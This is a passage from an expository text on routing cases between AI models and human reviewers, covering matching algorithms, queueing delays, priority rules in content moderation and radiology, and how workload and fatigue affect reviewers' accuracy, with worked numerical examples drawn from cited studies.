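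Such sequences are unlikely in a normal caseload. If every review saves between 1 and 10, even a rule that fills the slots as fast as possible achieves at least a tenth of the best total saving. If cases arrive in random order and each expert has one slot, a rule can guarantee $1/e$, or about 37%, of the best total. This rule leaves the first 37% of cases with the model. Each time a new case arrives after that, the rule finds the best assignment of all the cases so far and sends the new case to the expert it is matched with, if that expert is still free. *Online Matching Meets Sampling Without Replacement* (2024) reports that this ratio is the best possible.

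Another way to improve the guarantee is to let experts drop a case for a better one. In the example, Ana could drop case 4 when case 2 arrives, and Ben could drop case 3 for case 1, which would save the full 15. *Online Edge-Weighted Matching Beyond 0.55* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) notes that greedy assignment then guarantees half of the best total, whatever order the cases arrive in, and raises the best known guarantee to 55.6%. A review team could do this only with cases that nobody has started, because time already spent on a review can't be recovered.

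### Waiting for a small batch

A compromise is to hold cases briefly and assign a few at a time. If the four cases arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, greedy assignment gives case 1 to Ana and case 2 to Ben, which saves 11. If the bank assigns cases in pairs instead, it can give case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana, which saves 15. Waiting is worthwhile if delaying case 1 until case 2 arrives costs less than the extra 4 saved.

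When the cases arrive in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, however, assigning them in pairs saves only 3, because the first pair still uses both slots. A short wait helps the bank choose between reviewers, but the bank needs a value for their time to decide whether to keep it for later cases.

Longer batches reduce this problem but increase the delay. If a batch closes every hour and cases arrive evenly, the average case waits half an hour before anyone starts work on it. That may be acceptable for an account application, but not for an instant payment. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the system also enforced the workload shares less steadily when batches were very small.

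### When abilities are uncertain

Setting the prices described so far requires knowing what each expert would save. *Matching while Learning* (Johari, Kamble and Kanoria, 2016) studies a platform that must learn this. Each worker does $N$ jobs and then leaves. The platform knows how well each type of worker does each type of job, but not which type a new worker is. It subtracts a price for each type of job from the payoff of assigning it to a worker. These prices play the same role as those for a review team, although here jobs are scarce rather than experts' time.

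In one of their examples, experts can do both easy and hard jobs well, but novices can do only easy ones well. Suppose there are 70 experts and 30 novices for 50 easy jobs and 50 hard ones. Twenty experts have to do easy jobs, so the platform can mistake up to 20 experts for novices without any loss in performance. But if it mistakes a novice for an expert, it will assign the novice hard jobs, which the novice will do badly. The platform therefore needs stronger evidence to classify someone as an expert than as a novice. If there were enough easy jobs for everyone and they were worth as much as hard ones, it wouldn't need to distinguish experts from novices.

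The researchers' method first gives each new worker random jobs until it has a reasonable guess about their type. It then chooses jobs that test the guess efficiently, and finally gives the worker the jobs with the highest payoff after subtracting the prices. Several types of job often tie for a worker at this last stage. Breaking the ties carelessly can assign far more of some jobs than are available, so the practical version keeps adjusting the prices.

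Johari and colleagues prove that where learning conflicts with immediate payoff, the average loss per job shrinks in proportion to $\log N / N$, where $N is the number of jobs a worker stays for, and that no method can do better when $N$ is large. The loss per job for a worker who stays for 1,000 jobs is therefore about a seventh of that for one who stays for 100, so testing a new reviewer is a better use of scarce cases if that reviewer will stay. The theory assumes that the platform sees the result of each job before assigning the next, but a bank often can't do this with fraud cases.

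### Learning with a fixed budget of human time

Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, study one model and one human with a total budget $B$ for $T$ cases. The system starts without knowing how well either performs or how much each human review will cost. It defers case $x$ when

$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{h}}(x) - \frac{T}{B}\,\gamma_t\, \tilde c(x) > \tilde r_{\mathrm{m}}(x).$$

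Here $\tilde r_{\mathrm{h}}$ and $\tilde r_{\mathrm{m}}$ are the highest plausible rewards from the human and the model, given the results so far, and $\tilde c$ is the lowest plausible cost of a review. These optimistic estimates make the system try the human on kinds of cases it knows little about. The number $\gamma_t$ sets how heavily the system weighs the cost of human time. It rises when the system spends more than $B/T$ on a case and falls when it spends less.

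The researchers' guarantee requires a budget on the order of $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of cases. For 20 features and 50,000 cases, that is about 15,000, ignoring constant factors. In simulations of this size with a budget of 8,000, the average loss per case still shrank over time. Learning about the human was most useful when the human's strengths were unrelated to the model's weaknesses. When the human did best where the model did worst, deferring the model's weakest cases to the human worked nearly as well.

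Reid and colleagues also replayed answers that people had already given. In one dataset, 396 people each solved ten puzzles about packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. A simple algorithm did about as well on average but succeeded on different puzzles. With no budget limit, the system did much better than either the people or the algorithm alone. With tighter budgets, it fell substantially further short of the best plan because it had fewer human answers to learn from.

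The other dataset had 28,997 answers from 145 people who classified noisy images. The system did much worse when it could use only a quarter of the total human time and the model had no extra training on noisy images. People often classified images more accurately than this model, so the best plan was to get as many human answers as possible in the time allowed. But some answers took far longer than usual, and the system couldn't predict which. A system with a limit in hours therefore needs good estimates of review times as well as accuracy.

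In these experiments, the system received feedback on whether the model was right in every case, including those deferred to humans. The experiments also used a single budget for all human answers, so they didn't test separate limits for each expert.

### A sudden surge of fraud

All these methods rely to some extent on later cases resembling earlier ones. Suppose an analyst can review 100 cases a day. On an ordinary day, 1,000 cases arrive evenly, and reviewing them would save 10 each for 100 of the cases and 1 each for the rest. Assigning the analyst only cases that would save more than 5 selects the right 100 and saves 1,000. One afternoon, a fraud ring adds 200 cases that would save 30 each.

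| Rule | Ordinary day | Day with the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Review cases until the slots run out | 190 | 190 |
| Keep the price at 5 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Raise the price above 10 as soon as the surge starts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Reserve 60 slots for savings above 20 | 400 | 2,200 |
| Choose with hindsight | 1,000 | 3,000 |

With the price at 5, the analyst has used 50 slots by noon and fills the rest by about the 640th case, partly with ordinary cases. A system that updates its prices after 400 and 800 cases would react too late. Even an immediate update recovers only 200 of the 1,200 lost, because most of the loss comes from slots the analyst used in the morning. Assigning by workload share can exceed the analyst's limit of 100 cases, since a target of 10% would send the analyst 120 of the day's 1,200.

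Compared with a fixed price of 5, reserving slots gains 400 on a day with a surge but loses 600 on a day without one, when reserved slots go unused. It therefore does better on average only if surges happen on more than 60% of days. Releasing unused slots later in the day would reduce that loss.

Esfandiari, Korula and Mirrokni study this problem in internet advertising, where breaking news can suddenly change traffic (*Online Allocation with Traffic Spikes*, 2017). To their knowledge, no large advertising system used forecast-based methods without adjusting them for forecast errors. Their algorithm keeps comparing the forecast with actual traffic and combines a method that relies on the forecast with one that doesn't. Its guarantee improves with $\lambda$, roughly the share of the best plan's value that comes from forecast traffic. If the fraud ring had added only 50 cases, the best plan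 would have saved 500 on ordinary cases and 1,500 on the surge, so $\lambda$ would be 0.25.

Their guarantee doesn't carry over directly to reviewers. In their problem, an item uses up budget equal to its value, so a very valuable item takes a lot of capacity. A review takes one slot whether it saves 1 or 30, so an early mistake could lose much more value.

The example also assumes that the system identifies the surge cases as valuable. If the model misclassifies cases of a new kind of fraud as ordinary applications, it will estimate the savings from each at about 1, and a higher price will only make the analyst less likely to see them.

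## Queues: when deferred cases have to wait

Under a daily cap, a case that arrives after the reviewers have reached their limit goes back to the model. Many organisations let such cases wait instead. A bank can hold a suspicious application until an analyst is free, and a hospital needs a report on every X-ray, however busy its radiologists are. A queue gives reviewers more freedom over when they handle each case, but the delay can cause harm, which can become very large even while the reviewers still have spare time.

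### Waiting time and utilisation

In queueing theory, $\lambda$ usually stands for the average number of cases that arrive per hour, and $\mu$ for the average number a reviewer can complete per hour of work. Utilisation is $\lambda/\mu$. A queue is stable if its length settles around a long-run average, which requires utilisation below 1. If 11 cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can complete 10, the queue grows by about one case an hour. Even at a utilisation of exactly 1, the queue keeps growing in the long run, because the reviewer can never recover the time lost when it is empty.

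For a single reviewer, the simplest model gives the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review as

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

With a reviewer who can complete 10 cases an hour, the results are:

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 |
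| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 |

The last column follows from Little's law: the average number of cases in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time a case spends there. A review takes only six minutes on average, so nearly all of that time is spent waiting. The wait is long because $\mu - \lambda$ is also the rate at which the reviewer clears a backlog. At 9 arrivals an hour, the backlog shrinks by only one case an hour, so a backlog of 10 takes about 10 hours to clear.

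The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue is, that no case leaves before its review, and that the order of review does not depend on how long each case will take.

The assumption about review times matters a lot. If $S$ is the length of a review, the average wait before the review starts is

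$$W_q = \frac{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[S^2]}{2\,(1 - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[S])},$$

so a few very long reviews can delay everyone. Suppose 9 cases arrive per hour and every review takes exactly six minutes. The average wait is 27 minutes. Now suppose that an AI system drafts each decision. Checking a good draft takes three minutes, but one draft in ten contains a mistake that takes the reviewer 30 minutes to sort out. The average review falls to 5.7 minutes, while the average wait rises to about 51 minutes. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a queueing model to show that AI assistance can have this combination of effects, with less human time per task but longer waits.

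Content moderation at Facebook, now Meta, provides a more realistic example of the effect of utilisation. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator the company built to plan the work of its thousands of reviewers. In one example, managers consider giving reviewers in Texas an extra queue that colleagues in India and the Philippines have been handling. This would increase the Texas team's work from 1,601 hours to 1,653, out of 1,660 available. The team could still do all the work, but utilisation would rise from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343.

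That is a sevenfold increase from 3% more work. The single-reviewer formula predicts a similar increase, because the team's spare time falls from 59 hours to 7, a factor of about eight. A manager who checked only that the total hours fit within the team's capacity would miss this increase.

### When a less accurate reviewer is the better choice

Suppose Ana and Ben can each review 10 cases an hour, and 9 cases arrive per hour. Ana saves 1 unit more than Ben on every case. A cap of 10 cases an hour would let Ana take all of them. Her average load would be below the cap, so her capacity price would be zero. But each case would take an average of an hour, including waiting and review, while Ben had nothing to do.

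The table shows what happens if the organisation sends some cases to Ben at random. Each split is better than sending everything to Ana if an hour of delay costs more per case than the figure in the last column.

| Cases per hour to Ana and Ben | Average time in the system | Savings lost per hour | Worthwhile if an hour's delay costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 60 minutes | 0 | – |
| 8 and 1 | 27 minutes | 1 | 0.20 |
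| 7 and 2 | 17 minutes | 2 | 0.31 |
| 6 and 3 | 13 minutes | 3 | 0.42 |
| 5 and 4 | 11 minutes | 4 | 0.55 |

With the 6 to 3 split, Ana's cases take $1/(10-6)$ hours, or 15 minutes, and Ben's take $1/(10-3)$ hours, or about 9 minutes. The average is about 13 minutes. By Little's law, the number of cases in the system falls from 9 to about 1.93, which avoids 7.07 case-hours of delay per hour of operation. Ben's three cases lose 3 units in savings, or $3/7.07 \approx 0.42$ units for each case-hour of delay avoided.

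At a delay cost of 0.42, however, the 6 to 3 split does only as well as no sharing, and the 8 to 1 split is better than both. Most of the benefit comes from moving the first case. When Ana receives 9 cases an hour, a small increase in her arrivals adds 10 hours of total delay per extra case: one hour for the case itself and nine for the others. Sending that case to Ben would add only about six minutes. Moving from 7 and 2 to 6 and 3 is worthwhile only if an hour's delay costs more than about 1.5 units.

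A fixed split also ignores how many cases are waiting. If Ana has five cases and Ben has none, sending the next one to Ben gets it finished half an hour sooner on average. If Ana has none, there is no reason to send it to Ben. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) similarly argues that the decision to defer from a model to a human should depend on the current load as well as on which would do better.

### Shared queues and specialists

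When two reviewers have separate queues, one can be idle while cases wait for the other. Pooling avoids this by putting all the cases in one queue, from which each reviewer takes the next case when free. For two reviewers with equal speed $\mu$ and utilisation $\rho$, the average time in a shared queue is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu\,(1-\rho^2)}.$$

If 18 cases arrive per hour and two reviewers can each complete 10, splitting the cases evenly into separate queues gives an average time of 60 minutes from arrival to completion. Sharing one queue cuts this to about 32 minutes. The reduction is larger for bigger teams, which helps explain how Facebook's Texas reviewers could average about three minutes at 96% utilisation.

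Pooling conflicts with matching cases to experts. Suppose half of the 18 cases an hour suit Ana and half suit Ben, and each case that goes to the wrong reviewer loses 1 unit of savings. In a shared queue, half of the cases go to the wrong reviewer, which loses 9 units an hour. But pooling removes about 8.5 case-hours of delay per hour, so it is worthwhile only if delaying a case by an hour loses more than about 1.06 units.

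Specialists may also be faster. If concentrating on one kind of case raised each reviewer's speed from 10 cases an hour to 10.9, separate queues would be as quick as the shared one. Less busy reviewers would need a larger speed gain, about 25% if only 9 cases arrive per hour in total.

A good compromise is for each reviewer to keep a separate queue and help with the other queue only when their own is empty. If both reviewers are equally fast at both kinds of case, the average time is the same 32 minutes as with full pooling, because nobody is idle while a case waits. Fewer cases go to the wrong specialist, because reviewers always take matching cases first.

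### Which case to review next

When a reviewer becomes free, many cases may be waiting. Under the cμ rule, the reviewer first takes the case with the highest $c\mu$, where $c$ is the cost of delaying the case by an hour and $\mu$ is the rate at which the reviewer completes cases of that kind.

Suppose one case loses 6 units per hour of delay and takes half an hour to review, while another loses 2 units per hour and takes six minutes. Their values of $c\mu$ are 6 × 2 = 12 and 2 × 10 = 20, so the rule puts the less urgent case first. The total loss from delay is then 2 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.6 = 3.8, compared with 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2 in the opposite order. In general, reviewing case 1 before case 2 delays case 2 by $1/\mu_1$ hours and adds a loss of $c_2/\mu_1$, while the opposite order adds a loss of $c_1/\mu_2$. Case 1 should therefore go first when $c_1\mu_1 > c_2\mu_2$.

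Makhijani and colleagues could not rely on the theory behind this rule at Facebook because it assumes steady arrivals, enough reviewers to handle them, and costs that are known when a case arrives. A generalised version allows the cost of delay to grow faster as a case waits, but it makes the same assumptions. Facebook's arrivals and staffing changed over time. The harm from a post depended on its severity and how many people would see it, and reviewers found out the severity only by looking at the post.

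Experiments on the live system were also difficult because most reviewers could work on several queues, so changing one queue would affect others. QUEST therefore replays past cases under a proposed rule. It uses records of when each post entered the system, how long its review took, how its views grew, and which reviewers were logged in with the right skills. Whenever a simulated reviewer becomes free, the simulator gives them the highest-priority case they are qualified to handle.

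Any priority rule can leave some cases waiting for a very long time. Makhijani and colleagues tested a remedy for a queue in which some cases needed urgent escalation and all of them had a deadline. Each case's priority at time $t$ was

$$p(t) = p_{\text{escalate}} + \alpha \cdot \text{commit}(t),$$

where $p_{\text{escalate}}$ is the predicted chance that the case needs escalation and $\text{commit}(t)$ increases with the time the case has waited. A higher $\alpha$ reduced the share of cases that missed the deadline, but cases that needed escalation took longer.

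A whole queue can also go unreviewed if reviewers always work on the most important queue that has cases in it. Makhijani and colleagues compared such a strict ranking with fixed percentages, using three groups of queues, A, B and C. Most of the valuable cases were in A and C. The strict ranking took A first, then B, then C, while the percentage rule gave A and C together 60% of the reviews and B 40%. When reviewers were scarce, the strict ranking prevented more harm for the effort spent, because nearly all the work went to A. With more reviewers, the percentages did better because some of the work reached C. A strict ranking with C ahead of B might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that percentages are better in general.

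In the simulations, a reviewer was either qualified for a case or not. Makhijani and colleagues left matching posts to the most accurate reviewer for future work, noting that it would conflict with deciding quickly.

### X-rays at the bottom of the list

Hospitals often report X-rays in order of arrival. An AI system can instead move images with signs of urgent disease to the front of the queue. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated this change in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, using data from a university hospital in Hamburg. They took the timing of arrivals and reports from 1,408 examinations and the frequency of each disease from another 600. Two radiologists ranked eight findings by urgency, with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, at the top. The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays.

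The table gives the time from taking the X-ray to finishing the report, in minutes.

| Order of the worklist | Pneumothorax, average | Pneumothorax, longest | Normal, average | Normal, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI with few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI with few missed findings | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
| AI with few false alarms and a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
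| Perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

Prioritising more than halved the average wait for pneumothorax cases. Normal images took longer because changing the order doesn't give the radiologists any more time. The longest wait for pneumothorax increased because the AI missed 18% of these cases, and X-rays on which it found nothing went to the back of the list.

Reducing the missed cases to 5% did not solve this, because the AI then raised more false alarms, which put more images ahead of any pneumothorax it still missed. Setting a maximum waiting time, after which any image moved to the front of the list, cut the longest time for pneumothorax from 1,178 minutes to 979 and increased the average by only three minutes.

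Baltruschat and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the maximum wait solves the problem of missed findings. Even with the limit, the longest time for pneumothorax was 10% above the longest time when images were read in order of arrival, and for the other findings it was 40% to 50% above. A much shorter limit would not necessarily help, because nearly every image would reach it and the list would return to order of arrival. The longest times are also less reliable than the averages, since each is a single extreme value from tens or hundreds of thousands of simulated images.

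The simulation may overstate the AI's accuracy, because the researchers trained and measured it mainly on outpatients, while most of the hospital's patients were inpatients. The simulation also treated every case of a disease as equally urgent. But some evidence from real hospitals is consistent with its results. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19, though that median doesn't show what happened to patients whose bleeding the AI missed.

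Radiologists could also interrupt a report when an urgent image arrives. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models this for an AI that looks for blocked arteries in the brain. Interrupting saved patients with blockages more time than letting the radiologist finish the current image. The advantage disappeared in a very busy clinic, where other urgent images were usually waiting, so the radiologist was rarely working on a less urgent one.

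### Deciding which cases join the queue

The X-ray worklist has no admission decision, because radiologists eventually report every image. A social media platform cannot review every post, so it has to decide which ones are worth adding to the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, developed a method for this. In each period it makes three decisions:

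1. Classification. When a post arrives, the model keeps it or removes it straight away. This decision is provisional and stands unless a reviewer reverses it.
2. Admission. The system decides whether the post should also join the review queue.
3. Scheduling. The system chooses which waiting post the reviewers should look at next.

Because of the provisional decision, waiting is harmful only to the extent that the model may be wrong. Each post belongs to a type $k$, such as text or video. Let $r_k$ be the expected loss per period from the better provisional decision for that type, and $\ell_k$ the post's lifetime, the number of periods for which people would view it. Leaving the post without a review therefore costs $r_k \ell_k$ on average. If $Q_k$ posts of the same type are already waiting, the method, called BACID, admits the new one when

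$$\beta\, r_k\, \ell_k \ge Q_k.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how readily the system uses reviewers. The system also becomes less willing to use them as the queue grows, which happens when they fall behind, and more willing as they catch up. These queues contain real cases, unlike the virtual queues that Wu and colleagues used to balance workloads. To schedule reviews, BACID picks the post type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, then takes the oldest post of that type.

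In one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, a text post is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a wrong decision causes a loss of 1 per period, so $r_k$ is 0.5. The post's lifetime is 10,000 periods. A video is harmful 95% of the time, so removing it has an expected loss of only 0.05 per period, and its lifetime is 1,000 periods. With the recommended $\beta$ of about 0.0071, BACID would admit a text post if no more than 35 texts were waiting, but a video only if no other videos were waiting. If reviewers worked only on texts and completed one every two periods, a queue of 36 would take about 72 periods to clear, less than 1% of a text post's lifetime.

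Lykouris and Weng compare this with two simple policies. Suppose one post arrives per period and reviewers can complete one every two periods. If the system never asks for a review, the reviewers sit idle when they could have checked half of the posts. If it admits every post and reviewers take them in order, the queue grows by one post every two periods. Before long, reviewers reach each post only after its lifetime has ended, so reviewing prevents almost no harm.

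The guarantee bounds regret, the average extra loss per period compared with an ideal plan that has the same review capacity but no delays. Both simple policies can have regret proportional to the longest lifetime $\ell_{\max}$. With $K$ types of post and steady arrivals and staffing, BACID's regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{K \ell_{\max}}$, so if lifetimes become 100 times longer, the bound grows about tenfold. Lykouris and Weng prove that, in general, no deterministic policy with fixed rules can have regret that grows more slowly than the square root of the longest lifetime.

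In another simulation, the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for all lifetimes tested. A rule that adjusted admissions to the changing capacity but ignored the actual queue did much worse.

The rule needs to change when there are many types of post. If every type has its own short queue, congestion looks low for each type and the system admits too many posts overall. Lykouris and Weng solve this by combining types that take a similar time to review and using the length of the combined queue.

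### Why learning only from reviewed cases can fail

BACID assumes that the frequency of harmful posts is known for each type. If these frequencies have to be learned, reviews are the only source of correct answers. A common approach is to use optimistic estimates for options with little data, as Reid and colleagues did when learning about human reviewers. Here that would mean using the highest plausible value of $r_k$ in the admission rule, so that uncertain types get more reviews.

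Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely. In the simulation with texts and videos, only texts arrive at first, and they build up a long queue. Texts then keep arriving faster than the reviewers can handle them. When videos start to arrive, the optimistic rule admits a few, but the text queue is always longer, so the reviewers never get to the videos. With no videos reviewed, the system's estimate of their average harm stays at zero, and the system keeps them all on the platform. Keeping a video has an expected loss of 0.95 per period, compared with 0.05 for removing it.

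The optimistic rule fails because it counts only the benefit of correcting the reviewed post. By that measure, reviewing a text is better, even with the most generous estimate for videos. But the first few video reviews would also correct the provisional decision on every later video.

Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue for posts that are mainly useful as training data. A post joins it if the system's estimates are still too uncertain to show whether posts of that type are harmful on average. Reviewers take from this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time, so learning can't use up all their capacity. In the simulation, the system soon learned that most videos were harmful and started removing them. The extra loss from learning shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows.

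This method assumes that reviewers are always right and pools their capacity, so it doesn't choose between experts. Lykouris and Weng list handling reviewers with different skills as an open problem.

Saketos and colleagues study a similar problem with a language model that answers questions and an expert queue that holds up to eight of them. The system has the model's confidence in each answer, but gets a label for whether the answer was right only after an expert reviews it. It therefore uses the lowest plausible accuracy for each confidence level. This estimate is low for levels with little data, so the system defers more of those questions and collects more labels. If it used the average of past results instead, a few lucky answers early on could make it stop deferring at that level, and it would never get the labels needed to correct the estimate.

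The experiments tested the method with one question arriving per round and a 35% chance that the experts would complete a review. On medical exam questions, the models' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy, and a rule that assumed this confidence was accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method. On two sets of mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative, the same rule was competitive with one of the learning methods. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts could answer every question before the next one arrived. The experiments assumed that the experts were always right.

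A guarantee that a queue is stable does not always limit how long cases wait. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari and a co-author, 2026) proves that a learning policy gives human-service queues "mean-rate stability", which means that the average queue length divided by the elapsed time shrinks to zero. A queue that grew with the square root of time would meet this condition, even though its waits would keep growing.

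### How long to spend on each case

Reviewers can also shorten a queue by spending less time on each case. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) study a diagnostic service in which another test would make the diagnosis more accurate but delay the people waiting. *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments* gives the example of a triage nurse who orders tests for each patient.

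Suppose a further check takes six minutes and would reduce the expected loss from errors on the current case by 1.5 units. If each hour of delay adds a loss of 2 units per case, the check adds 0.2 units for the current case and for each case waiting behind it. The check is worthwhile with six others waiting, when the total loss from delay is 1.4 units, but not with seven, when it is 1.6. The true cut-off is lower, because the check also delays cases that arrive before the queue next empties. A fixed standard of thoroughness is therefore too strict when the queue is long or too lax when it is short.

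This is a deliberate choice to accept more errors, unlike mistakes caused by tiredness under a heavy workload. It also makes an expert's expected cost on a case depend on how many other cases are waiting, because the right amount of checking changes with the queue. The assignment methods assume that this cost is fixed.

*Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested in a laboratory how well people manage this trade-off. In the model behind the experiment, it is sometimes best to make a diagnosis with little or no information, or to stop waiting for a test result already on its way. Participants' decisions were systematically biased. In a deferral system, deciding without further information could mean returning the case to the model that deferred it, so a rule that withdraws cases from a long queue might work better than relying on reviewers to hurry by the right amount.

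## When workload changes how accurate reviewers are

The assignment methods treat each expert's expected cost on a case as fixed, so they assume Ana is equally likely to get a case wrong whether it is her first of the day or her hundredth. But people get tired, and they may hurry when many cases are waiting. Deferral can also change a reviewer's error rate, because a model that keeps the easy cases leaves people with harder ones and changes how often they see the fraud or disease they are looking for.

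### Fatigue and hurry in a cardiac unit

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tried to separate the effects of fatigue from those of hurry using records of 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients at a US teaching hospital. They measured load as the share of the unit's beds in use during a patient's stay, and overwork as how far above normal the load had been in the week before the patient arrived.

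The unit worked faster when it was busy. Stays were about 20% shorter when load was 10% higher. Overwork had the opposite effect. A week with load one percentage point above normal was associated with stays about 2% longer. In-hospital mortality, which averaged 6.8%, was about 2.2 percentage points higher when overwork was 0.1 higher, but it had no statistically significant association with current load.

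This is a correlation, although Kc and Terwiesch adjusted for 19 medical risk factors. A wave of infections, for example, could fill the unit one week and make the next week's patients sicker in ways those factors don't capture. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 90% higher odds of death for the same increase in overwork.

Other hospitals show different patterns. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* reports that in 203 California hospitals, stays got longer as occupancy rose, until occupancy passed a tipping point and hospitals began discharging patients early. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes a study in which hospital doctors' workload was not associated with deaths or readmissions.

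### What busy midwives do differently

The best causal evidence on workload concerns reviewers' decisions rather than their errors. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) studied 16,355 births at a large UK hospital, where midwives could deliver babies themselves or refer mothers to a doctor. Women's arrivals closely fitted a random process with a constant rate, so the variation between busy and quiet periods came close to a natural experiment. The study also used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from correlation.

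One study compared very quiet periods, with 0.39 other patients per midwife, to very busy ones, with 1.90, and found that outcomes did not become uniformly worse. In the busy periods, women whose labour had started naturally were 28.8% less likely to have an epidural. Women with induced labour, who tend to have more complex needs, were 14.2% more likely to be referred to a doctor.

Fraud analysts might respond to a backlog in a similar way, by skipping phone calls on simple applications and passing complicated applications to a senior colleague. The escalated cases would take up time that the assignment plan had given to other work.

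Hurrying can be worthwhile even if it causes more errors. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling radiologists' reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. Suppose a radiologist who normally misses 10% of tumours has time to read the scans of 50 patients with one tumour each, and so finds 45 tumours on average. Reading twice as fast raises the miss rate to 12.5%, but the radiologist can then read the scans of 100 such patients and find 87.5 tumours on average. Hurrying is a mistake only if someone or something else could have read the other 50 patients' scans well enough.

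### Radiologists' errors on busy shifts

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, examined 643 errors in brain and spine scans at a US academic hospital from 2014 to 2020. They found 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 on shifts with 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts with more than 28. When they grouped the shifts differently, those with 67 to 90 scans had 3.03 errors per 1,000. They describe this as 226% higher than the lowest rate, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher.

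These figures don't show that volume caused the errors. The researchers did not adjust for scan difficulty or shift length, and their checks detected only a fraction of all errors. If busy shifts contained simpler scans, the real effect of volume would be larger. The figures also don't separate the effects of tiredness and hurry. *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, an earlier study by the same group (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023), also looked at reading times. Errors were more likely with longer reading times as well as on busier shifts, according to AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*. We would not expect errors to be linked to longer readings if hurry were the main cause, though slow readings may be a sign of difficult scans.

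The common comparison of workload on shifts with and without errors is weaker still, because a longer list gives more opportunities for error even if accuracy stays the same. Health Imaging's *Experts call for guidelines limiting interpretations during busy shifts* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.58 scans during shifts with an error and 34.09 during shifts without one. Suppose a radiologist has a 1 in 500 chance of error on every scan, whatever the workload, and half the shifts have 20 scans and half have 60. Shifts with an error would then average about 50 scans and error-free shifts about 39. *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors* has the same problem when it reports that radiologists worked 21% harder on days when they made an error. That study found no significant increase in errors towards the end of the day.

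Comparing night and day shifts could also show the effect of fatigue, but the pace of work often differs too. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, seniors corrected slightly fewer emergency reports from night shifts than from day shifts, but the difference was not significant. The radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 during the day. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift, so limiting hours may matter as well as limiting cases.

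### A million mammograms

To isolate the effect of a long session, researchers need to compare reviewers' accuracy at different points in the session. Psychologists have long reported a vigilance decrement, in which people miss more of what they are searching for as time goes on. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues looked for this decrement in 360 readers who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England (*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 2024).

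In one study, cancer detection did not fall significantly as readers went through 200 mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. Their average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55.

A mammogram's position in a session was not random, but the data came from a trial in which some pairs of readers examined the same list in opposite orders. Recalls and reading times fell during the session in both orders, so differences between the women screened are unlikely to explain the pattern. Differences between readers are also an unlikely explanation, because the pattern remained when the researchers compared sessions of similar length.

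The result still does not rule out some loss of detection. For every five extra mammograms, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 mammograms, that interval corresponds to odds between about 21% lower and 3% higher. The readers also chose their own pace and breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which performance clearly declined over time only when images arrived at a high rate.

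In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers and raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000 women over the first 100 mammograms of a session. They made fewer errors in total, but the later readings were worse overall if a missed cancer does more than 50 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Harder cases and rarer targets

A reviewer's error rate can rise because her cases get harder, even if her skill doesn't change. Suppose Ana gets 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones wrong. If 90% of her cases are easy, her error rate is 3.8%. If a model takes over all the easy cases, her error rate rises to 20%. A system that estimates her accuracy on each case can allow for this, while one that uses her past average would send her too many cases. A manager might also mistake the rise for fatigue.

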